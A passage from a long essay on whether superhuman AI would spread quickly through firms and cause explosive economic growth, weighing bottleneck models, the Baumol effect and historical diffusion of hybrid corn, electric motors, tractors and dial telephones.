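Much of the hope for fast diffusion rests on AI cutting through the bureaucratic procedures of large firms. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that this misunderstands what the procedures are for. They describe AI as a social technology, meaning a systematic way of organising relations between people, as markets and bureaucracies are. Such technologies make a complicated world manageable by discarding detail, and the choice of what to discard helps some people and hurts others.

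Their example is the grain market of nineteenth-century Chicago. Dealers sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers in other cities could trade it without inspecting every load. Grain elevator owners then mixed good grain with worse until it only just qualified for the more valuable grade, and kept the profit. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the grading looked like a purely technical matter.

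Farrell and Shalizi argue that bureaucracies are frustrating partly because they have to meet several demands that nobody can measure on a single scale. There is no best design, only good-enough compromises. Adding AI will solve some problems and worsen others, and people will still disagree about which goals matter. *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, by Farrell, summarises the opposing view that a bureaucracy exists to carry out orders from the top and that its main fault is that the lower ranks don't. Farrell and Shalizi link this view to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the US federal administration, which used AI for many open-ended tasks, "often very badly".

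The accountancy firm's review hour shows how this might work in a business. The partner catches errors and, by signing, tells the client whom to blame. Juniors learn from the corrections, and the partner may notice that a client is in financial trouble. An AI reviewer could catch more errors, but the partners could still argue about the review's other purposes, even if a more intelligent AI described the trade-off better.

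Still, the argument applies less to firms than to governments. A firm can use profit as a rough common measure in many of these disputes, and its owners can overrule the partners or sell the business. Farrell and Shalizi also concentrate on language models, which they regard as compressed summaries of text, and superhuman AI would have to do more than that description suggests. Their point about conflicting goals would hold however much the technology improved. But a new firm can choose a different compromise and see whether customers prefer it, without having to settle the disputes inside an old one.

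### The position in November 2026

By late 2026, people on this side of the debate had become more explicit about how much they expected from AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect the pace of society's transformation to depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on progress in AI.

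Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Many sceptics end their argument there, but Kapoor and colleagues ask whether testing could become faster too, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

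They have also begun to pay more attention to AI that automates AI research. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had barely discussed it because a better technical design can't remove external obstacles, but they admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI research were automated. STABL plans to measure progress towards such automation. Its founders see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Running a company is among the most open-ended kinds of work, so this gap matters for forecasting when AI could reorganise a firm, though much less once AI is superhuman at management.

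In the 2026 position, the pace of change is partly a matter of choice. If a regulator found a safe way to halve the length of drug trials, change could happen faster. Kapoor and colleagues want reforms of this kind, so their view allows for AI to spread much faster than electricity did, though they don't estimate how much faster. They also don't explain what would happen to organisations that refused to change while their competitors did.

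### Whether new firms could bypass the old ones

None of these writers fully answers the claim that new firms could bypass slow ones. Narayanan came closest in the conversation with Cotra, who asked about AI that could start and run a successful company. He doubted that the idea made sense, because a company succeeds by having an edge over its rivals, and those rivals could use copies of the same AI.

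Cotra replied that people might then be unable to compete without AI, and might remain chief executives in name only while AI made the decisions. Narayanan agreed that the world was heading that way, but expected the change to come gradually over decades. He compared competing without AI to running a company without the internet today. He said he would substantially change his views if AI companies began to let AI lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums of money.

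His point about copies is a good reason to doubt that one AI-run firm could stay ahead of others with the same AI, but a firm without AI could still fall behind. If anything, his point suggests that competition would spread AI faster, because every rival could rent the same AI and no firm could safely wait. The change might still take decades, but the reason would have to be something other than AI giving firms no advantage.

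*Lab vs. Life* raises the objection more directly: nimble start-ups, lightly regulated countries, or companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws could all outcompete more careful organisations. Drawing on Narayanan and Kapoor, it answers that safety concerns would still limit adoption, through laws, consumers' preferences and companies' fear of liability or a public backlash. That is plausible for surgery but less so for bookkeeping, and Uber grew despite the taxi laws.

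Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that rivals in law and scientific research may use higher productivity to escalate against one another without producing much of value to society. Two companies in a lawsuit could each file ten times as many documents without either gaining an advantage. In that case, competition would spread AI very quickly but leave the public little better off.

New firms built around AI are organised differently from other start-ups. *AI-Native Firms*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, compares American start-ups built around AI between 2020 and 2024 with others of the same industry and age. The AI-based firms were 25% smaller and had flatter hierarchies, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower. Investors valued them about as highly as the other start-ups, which suggests more value per employee. But valuations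 reflect what investors expect, and needing 25% fewer people is a much smaller change than needing 90% fewer.

A new AI-run firm would still need time to build a track record. Clients can't easily tell a good tax return from a bad one, for example, and a mistake may surface only when the tax authority examines the return, say three years later. The firm could prepare a million returns in its first year and still have no record of how they fared, and more computing power would not bring the examinations forward. It could get round part of this problem by having its AI redo old returns whose outcomes are already known and publishing the results.

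The firm would also need insurance against its mistakes. Human accountants in different offices tend to make different errors, so their insurers rarely face all the claims at once. An AI that misread a tax rule might misread it in every return it prepared. Insurers could therefore limit how many clients the firm took on, even if its average error rate was far below a human firm's. An established firm with plenty of capital could expand more easily.

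Unwritten knowledge is a smaller obstacle. Nobody at a start-up would know that a particular client always forgets to mention a foreign bank account. But the start-up could hire a few experienced people from its rivals to teach its AI, and it could ask each client for the rest.

How quickly customers change may matter most. Suppose one client in ten reconsiders its accountant each year. Even if new firms won every one of those clients, they would need more than six years to serve half the market and about fifteen to serve 80% of it. If three in ten reconsidered each year, those times would fall to about two years and four and a half years. Business customers may also have to alter their software, contracts and staff routines to suit a new supplier, so even a seller that could expand overnight would have to wait for them. But clients might switch faster if the savings were larger, since one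 who would never change accountant to save 5% might do it within a month to save 80%.

An investor could avoid much of the wait by buying an old firm, with its clients, insurance and reputation, and replacing the way it does its work. The investor would then have to reorganise the firm, which a start-up avoids, but could dismiss managers who resisted. New firms should find it easiest to grow without buying an old one where customers can judge the work at once and change supplier cheaply, as with routine translation or simple software. Audit, medicine and complex legal work are much harder to enter, because buyers depend on reputation and mistakes may take years to appear.

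## The case that bottlenecks would hold growth down after AI has spread

Growth might still fall far short of 20% or 30% a year even if every firm adopted superhuman AI within a year, with no resistance from partners, insurers or cautious clients. Accountancy firms could finish every tax return in the country in an afternoon, but people need only one return a year. They would spend the savings on other things, such as a house or a place in a care home, which AI might not have made any easier to supply.

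Economists call whatever limits total output a bottleneck. The bottleneck argument is strongest if AI can do only desk work, because people would still have to do all the physical work. Many economists who make the argument also apply it to AI that controls robots. They expect some tasks to stay hard to automate for a long time, or to take time that no machine can shorten.

### A model in which every task is needed

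In the debate with Besiroglu, Clancy explains the argument with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In the model, new technology requires an enormous number of tasks, from developing theories and running experiments to working out how to manufacture and distribute an invention. Inventors can't skip any of them. When they complete them all at the usual pace, the economy grows by 2% a year.

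In a simple example, 100 such tasks each take one person a year. AI then does 50 of them instantly. If the 50 people it replaces stop working, progress is no faster, because the other tasks still take a year. If they retrain and join their colleagues, two people work on each remaining task and finish it in six months, so progress is twice as fast. This generously assumes that anyone can learn any job and that two people work twice as fast as one.

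In Clancy's other example, research also gets harder, so each task needs 1% more hours every year to keep progress at the same pace. If each year machines take over 1% of the tasks people still do, the people they free add 1% to the workforce on the remaining tasks. The two changes cancel out, so growth would still be 2% after about 70 years, when machines would be doing half of the original tasks.

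In this model, automating half the tasks doubles the speed of progress if it happens at once, but only keeps the speed steady if it takes 70 years. Clancy thinks the gradual case fits the twentieth century. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly line workers and people who did calculations by hand, but American growth hardly changed. Growth becomes explosive in the model only if automation speeds up greatly or reaches every task.

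If superhuman AI spread quickly and took over 90% of the tasks at once, progress would be ten times faster and growth would rise from 2% to about 20%. Growth might not stay that high, because in Clancy's example research gets 1% harder for every 2% of growth. If that is because people have already made the easier discoveries, faster progress would use up the remaining ones sooner. Without further automation, growth would then fall to 10% after about ten years. The model therefore allows a burst of very fast growth, and its length depends on how soon AI takes over the remaining tasks.

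Besiroglu accepts that tasks limit one another, but thinks the gains could still be enormous. If AI could do 75% of all tasks, he estimates conservatively that a tenfold increase in digital workers would have the same effect as doubling every human input. He expects at least a tenfold increase, because digital workers run on chips and investors can pay for more chips. Even if AI could never do the remaining quarter of tasks, he thinks output could rise ten- to a hundredfold. As with Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold rise, whether that counted as explosive growth would depend on how long it took.

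### Why a sector that improves can come to matter less

The Baumol effect is the rise in the share of spending that goes to activities whose productivity grows slowly. Suppose households spend $20 of every $100 on legal, accounting and design work. AI then cuts the price of this work by 90%, and households buy 50% more of it. They now spend $3 on it, which leaves $97 for everything else.

If the price of some work falls from $20 to $2, its buyers save $18. If the price then falls tenfold again, they save only $1.80. The engineers may have achieved just as much the second time, but there was far less spending left to save.

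A sector also adds less to growth as its share of spending falls. A sector that becomes ten times as productive in a decade improves by about 26% a year. That adds about five percentage points to national productivity growth while the sector accounts for 20% of spending, but less than one point once its share has fallen to 3%.

This result depends on demand rising only a little. If households bought twenty times as much at a tenth of the price, they would spend $40 on this work, and its progress would count for more in overall growth than before. Demand for tax returns would not rise that much, but demand for medical research might.

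Computers are a useful test because their price has fallen so far. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford tracked the share of US business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing power has grown enormously. Jones and Tonetti take this as evidence that tasks are complements.

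But computers' share has fallen surprisingly little. If computing became a hundred times cheaper after 2000 and firms found no new uses for it, the elasticity of substitution of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume would imply a drop in computers' share to about 0.2%. The actual share stayed far higher, probably because firms kept giving computers new tasks. If firms do the same with AI, AI-intensive sectors may shrink much less than in the example of legal and accounting work.

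### Cowen's argument about slow sectors and slow people

The economist Tyler Cowen (2025) argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that the Baumol effect will slow growth more as AI improves. A large part of GDP already comes from inefficient sectors that governments run or subsidise, and he expects these sectors, universities among them, to be slow to adopt AI or to use it well. As AI makes the rest of the economy more productive, these sectors will take up a larger share of spending.

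Cowen also argues that human bottlenecks limit growth more as AI gets better. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs depends on how fast regulators approve them. Other limits could come from energy supplies or staff who hate AI.

The most extreme form of this argument is the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. It is named after the rubber seals whose failure in the cold destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In some kinds of work, the worst performer sets the level for the whole team. Cowen's example is a basketball team with one weak defender, which lets the other team keep taking open shots. In teams of people and AI, the people will soon be the weakest members, so Cowen thinks much of any further gain in the AI's intelligence will be wasted.

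This argument is convincing as long as people have to do some of the work. But a firm whose slowest worker is a person could give that job to AI too. If AI is superhuman at most work, competition would push firms to do so wherever customers and the law allowed it. Cowen's point about sluggish public sectors is harder to answer, because those sectors face much less competition.

Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. After thirty years, growth of 2.5% would leave people about 16% richer than growth of 2% would. Cowen bases the guess partly on how rarely American growth has moved far from 2%, but admits to having no satisfactory explanation for that stability. The record is a good reason to doubt confident forecasts of 30% growth. But without an explanation, it is hard to say whether growth would stay near 2% after the arrival of a technology that could replace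 human labour.

### Many small obstacles

Clancy expects what he calls "a billion little bottlenecks" to keep slowing the rate at which AI takes over tasks. Apart from regulation, they fall into several groups:

- **Physical work.** Robots that can do manual work may not arrive along with the software.
- **Materials.** Some industries may run short of raw materials, such as rare earth metals, that no amount of thinking can replace.
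- **Waiting.** Crops take a season to grow, and researchers have to wait for a disease to progress before they know whether a treatment works. People also have only so many hours a day in which to watch films or play games.
- **A taste for human service.** People still go to concerts even though they can hear the best performances ever recorded at home, and many prefer to learn in a classroom.
- **Zero-sum uses.** Rival advertisers, political parties and companies in patent disputes could all use more AI against one another without producing anything extra.

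Besiroglu answers several of these. He says a material can limit growth only if it is vital to the economy, very hard to replace even with much better technology, and so scarce that a huge effort couldn't raise the supply about tenfold. He hasn't seen anyone show that a particular material meets all three conditions.

He also thinks researchers could run many of their slow experiments at the same time. A company that launches one rocket a year and learns from each failure needs ten years for ten launches. If time were the scarcest resource, it could build dozens of designs and launch them almost together. Many of the rockets would be wasted, but a much richer economy could afford that. AI could also design more informative experiments and replace some experiments with simulations.

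Running experiments in parallel works well for choosing between designs, but it can't shorten an experiment that has to run for years. To learn what a drug does to people over ten years, researchers have to follow patients for ten years, however many they recruit, unless a simulation becomes good enough to replace the trial. Clancy regards replies of this kind as speculative. He thinks the unknowns could turn out in a way that allows explosive growth, but that most of the ways they could turn out would not.

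Clancy does not think any one of these obstacles would be enough to prevent explosive growth, but they add up, with materials holding back one sector, time another and human tastes a third. In the model with 100 tasks, one obstacle that kept AI out of 5% of the tasks would still allow progress to become twenty times faster. Six such obstacles, each affecting a different 5%, would leave people with 30% of the tasks. Progress could then be only about three times faster, and growth would rise from 2% to nearly 7%.

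The Baumol effect would then make the remaining obstacles more important, because the goods AI could produce freely would become cheap and make up a smaller share of GDP. Clancy suggests that by the time firms had overcome most of the obstacles, much of the economy might consist of zero-sum contests, protected professions and services that people want other people to provide.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the obstacles are independent. Materials, slow experiments and a lack of robots are all partly engineering problems, so AI good enough to solve one might well help with the others. But better engineering wouldn't remove a preference for human performers.

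### Whether investment would move to whatever is scarce

As AI made desk work cheap, the work it couldn't do would become relatively expensive. Besiroglu expects investors to respond by trying to automate that work. If good robots were still missing, for example, manufacturing and construction would stay expensive while knowledge work got cheaper, and anyone who could build a good robot would make a fortune.

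*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) makes a similar objection to Jones and Tonetti's model, in which new ideas improve machines across all tasks through one general process. Coey expects that in practice there would be strong incentives to aim research at the bottlenecks. He also suggests adding digital workers to the model. Their numbers would grow with investment in AI, which could directly relieve the shortage of human labour.

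Clancy's point that a growing incentive to automate has not sped up American growth applies here too. But until now, research on automation has depended on scarce human researchers. With superhuman AI, the supply of research effort could grow along with the incentive. Investment should therefore be much better at removing bottlenecks caused by a lack of know-how, such as clumsy robots, than those caused by waiting or by people's preferences.

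### What Jones and Tonetti's simulations show

Jones and Tonetti quantify the bottleneck argument with a model in which either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once machines are cheaper. They call the slow tasks weak links because those tasks limit total output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, total output stays finite even if output from some tasks is infinite.

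They applied the model to American business between 1950 and 2023, when the share of tasks done by machines rose from about a third to about four fifths. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened, even with machines still improving at their old tasks. Most of the growth came from giving machines new tasks, which superhuman AI would also let firms do.

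There are no good records of which tasks machines did in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks and estimate how far firms had automated them. They call this measurement "heroic". The historical results are fragile, because the minimum gap of 3.6 points shrinks to 0.1 if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate the one-time gain if machines became infinitely productive at some share s of the economy. GDP would be multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution. They assume that cognitive labour earns half of all pay, or about a third of GDP. Automating all of it would then raise GDP by just under 19% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if σ is 0.5, and by almost 240% if σ is 0.75.

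This calculation holds everything else fixed, so the people whom AI replaces produce nothing, like the inventors who stay at home in the model with 100 tasks. If they moved into manual work and doubled its supply, the same model would give a gain of about 48%. That is still modest for unlimited thinking, but the very low estimates depend partly on what displaced workers do next.

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Automation produces more ideas, the ideas improve machines, and better machines can take over more tasks. One simulation continues the historical pattern of American business, and in the other, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

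| | Past patterns continue | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but only after about 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
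| If people must always do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

No real economy can have infinite income, so that result means only that growth passes every limit in the model. The simulation's numbers are also preliminary. In slides from May 2026, Jones puts growth in 2040 higher, at 13%, in the faster version.

Whether people keep a small share of tasks greatly affects growth, but only in the long run. If past patterns continue, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether people keep 3% of tasks or none. In a middle case, the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth then very slowly approaches 19% a year, just below the 20% threshold in Clancy and Besiroglu's debate. Jones and Tonetti's weak links therefore delay explosive growth but do not rule it out.

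In both versions, machines take over tasks gradually, at speeds based on history. Neither starts with AI that can already do most work better than people, so they are more informative about how long automation might take than about what would happen once superhuman AI had spread.

A blogger who heard Jones speak attributes almost all of their disagreement to when robots will be able to do general work (Bayesian Investor, *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026). Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep calming patients with dementia, rewiring renovated buildings and running kindergarten classes for at least several more decades. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Human labour would then no longer be the weak link, but something else, such as energy, might be.

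If superhuman AI can do physical work, the blogger's reply largely rebuts the simulations' slow timelines. An energy shortage could still limit output as a labour shortage did, but firms can build power stations much faster than a country can raise adults. If AI can do only desk work, the reply fails and most of Jones and Tonetti's weak links remain.

### What happens when the last bottlenecks go

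Besiroglu argues that strong bottlenecks would delay explosive growth and then make it more sudden. When people still do 50 of the 100 tasks, automating one more makes progress only 2% faster, but when they do only two, automating one doubles its speed. Earlier automation builds up a lot of capacity that the economy can't use until the last tasks are automated. Jones likewise expects the large gains to come only after AI has removed the vast majority of the weak links. Several years of ordinary growth after AI had spread would therefore be weak evidence that growth would stay ordinary.

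In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks which tasks people would still do in the very long run if computing power grew without limit and AI could do any task given enough of it. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless there is more of that work or it becomes ever more valuable. Likely examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning that growth can continue without more of it and without its price rising too far. He suggests crafts, hospitality and judicial work as possible examples.

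Restrepo proves that AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work. If AI left some of that work entirely to people, the rest of the economy would keep expanding while the human part stayed the same size, so the human work would become more and more valuable. Eventually it would be worth using almost any amount of computing power to do more of it. People might keep doing such work alongside AI, but they would no longer limit how much of it got done.

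Output then grows as fast as computing power. If AI also does research, output grows faster, at the growth rate of computing power multiplied by 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β were 2 and computing power grew by 20% a year, output would grow by 30%. That would reach Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold, though it isn't an explosion in the mathematical sense, because growth doesn't go to infinity unless computing power does.

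The result also limits the Baumol effect. Suppose AI could do a judge's work for $10 million a year in computing power. Courts would keep human judges only while they were cheaper, so judges could never earn more than $10 million. If the economy kept growing, their pay would shrink to a negligible share of income. Cowen's slow sectors can come to make up most of the economy only if their prices keep rising, and the option of replacing people with AI would cap those prices.

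The ceiling exists only if AI is an acceptable substitute at some price. Restrepo thinks enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether anyone would deny a sick child the best medical attention because a machine provided it. Few parents would, but a concertgoer who wants to hear a person play may not accept a machine at any price, and a court can't replace a judge with AI if the law requires a human. Such work would hold growth back only if people wanted ever more of it as they became richer.

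Restrepo's proof does not include a timeline. While computing power is scarce, AI would start with the tasks that need the least of it, and the tasks that need the most might stay with people for years. These bottlenecks would last until chipmakers and power companies had built enough capacity, however quickly firms adopted AI.

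## Whether larger gains make firms adopt faster

Clancy points out that a growing incentive to automate has not sped up American growth. But it may still have made firms adopt each new technology sooner, which is all the first link requires. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treat the slow spread of past technologies as a guide to AI. Economists have measured that spread since the 1950s. They found that more profitable technologies spread faster, but that some very valuable ones took decades to spread, for reasons that may or may not apply to superhuman AI.

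### Hybrid corn and the logistic curve

In the early 1930s American farmers began planting hybrid corn, which grows from seed that breeders produce by crossing inbred plants. Iowa farmers went from planting it on 10% of their corn land to 90% much faster than Alabama farmers did. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, set out to explain such differences. The economist Zvi Griliches took the share of corn land under hybrid seed in each state and in smaller districts, and fitted a logistic curve to each. On this S-shaped curve, the share at time t is

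K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

where K is the ceiling that the share eventually reaches, a determines how early the spread begins, and b is its speed.

The curve follows from assuming that adoption grows in proportion both to the share of people who have adopted and to the share who have not. If b is 1 and everyone eventually adopts, the share rises by 9 percentage points a year when 10% have adopted, by 25 points at the halfway mark, and by 9 points again at 90%. Growth is slow at the start because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few people are left to switch. An area takes four years to go from 12% to 88% with this value of b, and eight years with half that value.

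Hybrid corn yielded about 15–20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so it added the most bushels where yields were already high. Land that gave 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 to 10, while land that gave 20 gained 3 to 4. Griliches explained in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) that farmers switched faster where the gain per acre was larger and where each farm grew more corn. These two measures of profit accounted for much of the difference in speed between areas.

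Griliches gave two reasons for this. People respond faster to a larger reward, and they need less time to notice a large difference when results vary from year to year. Iowa farmers doubted the new seed at first, and almost none planted it on all their corn land the first time. The second reason applies well to AI. An accountancy firm might need years to find out whether software saves 2.5% of its staff's time, because its workload varies by more than that. If AI did all the work at a fifth of the current payroll cost, the partners would know within months.

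Part of the delay came from the supply of seed rather than from farmers. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to the areas where they could sell the most. Parts of Iowa had reached 10% adoption by 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia reached it only after 1948, mainly because southern farmers had no good hybrids to buy until the mid-1940s.

Low profits are also hard to separate from poverty, because farmers with poor corn land were usually poor themselves. Griliches's best reply was that farmers on the western edge of the Corn Belt, who weren't especially poor, also switched slowly. Yields there were low and unreliable, and hybrids often weren't profitable.

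### Twelve innovations in four industries

In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), the economist Edwin Mansfield asked the same question about firms. He collected data on how quickly large firms in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways began using twelve important innovations, such as diesel locomotives and continuous mining machines. On average, it took five to ten years for half the firms in an industry to start using an innovation.

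Mansfield used the logistic curve to estimate how fast each innovation spread, then tested what those speeds depended on. More profitable innovations spread faster, and those that required more investment spread more slowly. According to Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, profitability and investment together accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in speed. That is a close fit, but it comes from only twelve innovations, all of which succeeded.

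Firms also took years to switch fully to a technology after they started using it. In a later study of 30 American railways, Mansfield found that over 70% took more than eight years to switch completely to diesel, and 10% took more than 14. An accountancy firm that starts using AI for one kind of tax return might likewise take years to use it for the rest.

Later studies cover a much wider range of technologies. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, list how long various technologies took to spread from 10% to 90%:

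| Technology | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, depending on the area | 4–12 |
| Basic oxygen furnaces for making steel | More than 20 |
| Diesel locomotives | 25 |
| High-pressure coal-fired generators | More than 25 |
| Steam locomotives | 54 |
| Most of the 265 innovations in a broad survey | 15–30 |

The differences fit Mansfield's result about investment, because a farmer could try a bag of seed on one field, while a steelmaker had to buy a furnace.

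### How far the pattern extends to superhuman AI

Superhuman AI would offer a far larger gain than hybrid corn, and a firm could rent it without buying equipment. Griliches's and Mansfield's results imply that firms would adopt it very quickly, at least for desk work, but they don't show how quickly, because neither economist studied anything nearly as valuable. If adoption speed rose in proportion to the gain, a technology five times as profitable as hybrid corn would go from 10% to 90% adoption in less than a year in places where hybrid corn took four years.

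Adoption can't keep speeding up in proportion to the gains, though. A farmer could harvest a trial crop only once a year, however good the seed was. Many accountancy clients need their main work done once a year, so a firm that missed one season might have to wait for the next. Such fixed delays hardly matter when a technology takes 25 years to spread, but they could take up most of the adoption time if everything else happened within months.

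The low price of renting AI may also understate the cost of adopting it. The high price of a diesel locomotive made up much of what a railway had to invest. An accountancy firm might spend little on AI subscriptions but a great deal on reorganising its work, retraining its staff and checking the results. If those costs count as part of the investment, AI could be expensive to adopt, and Mansfield's result would predict a slower spread. Hybrid corn avoided this problem because, as Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) note in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, it did not require dramatic changes in farming practices.

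The logistic curve explains little about what causes adoption. Griliches later wrote that he was "not entirely happy" with it because it treated time as the cause. He had experimented with a model in which adoption depended directly on profitability, which could change as the technology improved. Metcalfe adds that very different processes can produce similar curves. What users would have had to do to adopt a valuable technology, and what they would have gained at the time, are more useful for finding out why it spread slowly than the shape of the curve.

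### Factories that were still worth running

Electric motors took about 45 years from their first use in a factory to become the usual way of driving American machinery. Around 1900, steam engines still provided about 80% of the power, according to Devine (1983). *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites the economic historian Paul David's figure of less than 5% for electric motors. Electric motors' share of manufacturing power then rose to just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

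In *Computer and Dynamo*, David compared the electrification of factories with the spread of computers to explain why rapid innovation could coincide with disappointing productivity growth. In a steam-powered factory, heavy shafts and belts carried power to the machines. Many owners at first kept the old shafts and used electric motors to turn them in sections, with each section driving a group of machines. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Builders could then use lighter, single-storey designs, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and a fault in one department no longer stopped the whole plant.

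Productivity rose sharply once factories changed in this way. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than inputs of labour and capital. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that it grew more than 5% a year faster between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. But total factor productivity in the whole private economy rose by only about 22% over the same decade, or 2% a year.

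David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked well enough. Suppose a steam-powered mill spent $80 on wages, fuel and materials for each bale of cloth. A new electric mill would spend $70, plus $20 to pay for the building and machines, so it would have to charge at least $90. The old mill could charge the same and still cover its $80, so competition would not force its owner to rebuild before the mill wore out.

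Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914–17, as large power stations replaced generators in individual factories. Real industrial wages were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the delay came from redesigning factories and how much from waiting until redesign was worthwhile.

A larger gain would have shortened the wait. If the electric mill had spent only $30 a bale on wages, fuel and materials, it could have covered all its costs at a price of $50. The old mill spent more than $50 a bale on those three items alone, so its owner would have had to rebuild or close. Superhuman AI might create cost differences this large. Firms that do desk work would also have less to scrap, since an accountancy firm could keep its offices and computers.

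Physical work would be more like electrification. AI could design a better factory in an afternoon, but people or robots would still have to build it. Robots able to use the same tools and corridors as people might start in the old buildings, much as the first electric motors drove the old shafts. Owners would then get part of the gain early and the rest only when they rebuilt.

### Why farmers kept their horses

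American farmers were also slow to adopt the tractor. They had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. Many economic historians thought farmers had waited too long. By one estimate, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but hadn't.

Manuelli and Seshadri disagree. They built a model of American farming between 1910 and 1960 in which farmers can rent any machine or animal and always choose the most profitable mix. The model leaves out habit, ignorance and difficulty in borrowing. Given the actual wages, prices and improvements in tractors, it still produced a slow, S-shaped spread of tractors that closely matched what happened.

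Improvements in tractors and changes in farm wages explain most of the timing of tractor adoption. An index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm wages halved between 1930 and 1934, then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Farming with horses took more labour than farming with tractors, so rising wages made it relatively expensive. The model would predict about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s if wages had stayed at their 1910 level, and far fewer in every decade if tractors had never improved.

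The close match is somewhat less impressive than it looks. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters so that it had the right numbers of tractors and horses relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960, and they adjusted farm productivity so that output matched the records. The main test is therefore how well the model predicts the path between those years. It also predicted the fall in farm employment fairly well, though it wasn't designed to. These results show that a long delay in adoption is poor evidence that farmers were slow to switch once tractors became profitable, although some may have been.

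Gross reaches a compatible conclusion in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* by examining the kinds of work tractors could do. Tractors spread quickly in the few uses that suited early models, and more widely once manufacturers developed general-purpose machines. Superhuman AI would be general-purpose from the start, which would largely remove this cause of delay. But if it could do only desk work, firms might still wait for better robots, as farmers waited for better tractors.

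Falling wages could cause a new delay, however. Farmers had less reason to replace horses with tractors in the early 1930s because labour had become cheap. Similarly, if the first firms to adopt AI laid off many accountants and accountants' pay fell, the remaining firms would save less by replacing theirs. This would matter most while computing power was scarce and AI cost only slightly less than people, and much less if AI could do the same work for a small fraction of their pay.

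### AT&T and the telephone operators

AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, took far longer to adopt new technology than most farmers or factories. Telephone operators at first connected every call by hand at a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch that could do this work in 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until thirty years later. Dial telephones made up 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the company replaced its last manual exchange in 1978.

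Few firms have had stronger reasons to automate a job than AT&T. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up more than half of its staff. Operating costs rose faster than the network because the number of possible connections grew roughly with the square of the number of customers. A city with 45,000 subscribers had more than a billion. AT&T's engineers expected mechanical switches to reduce the need for operators by 70–80%. The company had plenty of capital and made its own equipment.

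AT&T delayed partly because of the machines themselves. Its tests in the early 1900s found that they offered no worthwhile savings and no better service than operators, and they caught up only around 1917. But Feigenbaum and Gross emphasise how closely the operators' work was tied to the rest of the business. Operators helped lost callers, timed calls and wrote the tickets for billing. To replace them, AT&T had to change its telephones, directories, buildings and accounts, and teach the public to dial. Customers were also used to asking for an exchange by name, which they couldn't dial until AT&T printed letters beside the digits.

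Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to explain why automating one task at a time may not pay. Each activity in the firm, such as billing, combines its own task with a central task, such as connecting calls. Automating either task saves α/2, but the firm also saves β when it does both by hand or both by machine. If it automates only the central task, it saves α/2 but loses β.

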